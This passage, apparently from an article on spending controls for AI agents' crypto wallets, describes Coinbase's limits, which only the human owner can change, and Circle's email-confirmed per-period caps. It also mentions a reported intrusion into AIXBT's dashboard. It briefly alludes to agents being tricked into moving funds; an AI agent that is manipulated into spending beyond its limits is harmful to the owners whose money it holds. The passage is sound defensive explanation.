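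These limits restrict the agent much more than the account's owner. Coinbase says that in a separate wallet that agents can use, only the human can change the spending limits or send funds to any address. This protects against a tricked or mistaken agent, but an intruder who gets into the human's side of the wallet gains both powers. That is close to what rxbt said happened with AIXBT's dashboard.

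Circle's *custom policies*, a guide from the company that issues USDC, describes a way to make that harder. Anyone who sets limits on an agent's wallet must specify caps per transaction, day, week and month, and confirm them with a one-time code sent by email. An intruder could raise the caps only with access to both the wallet login and the owner's email.
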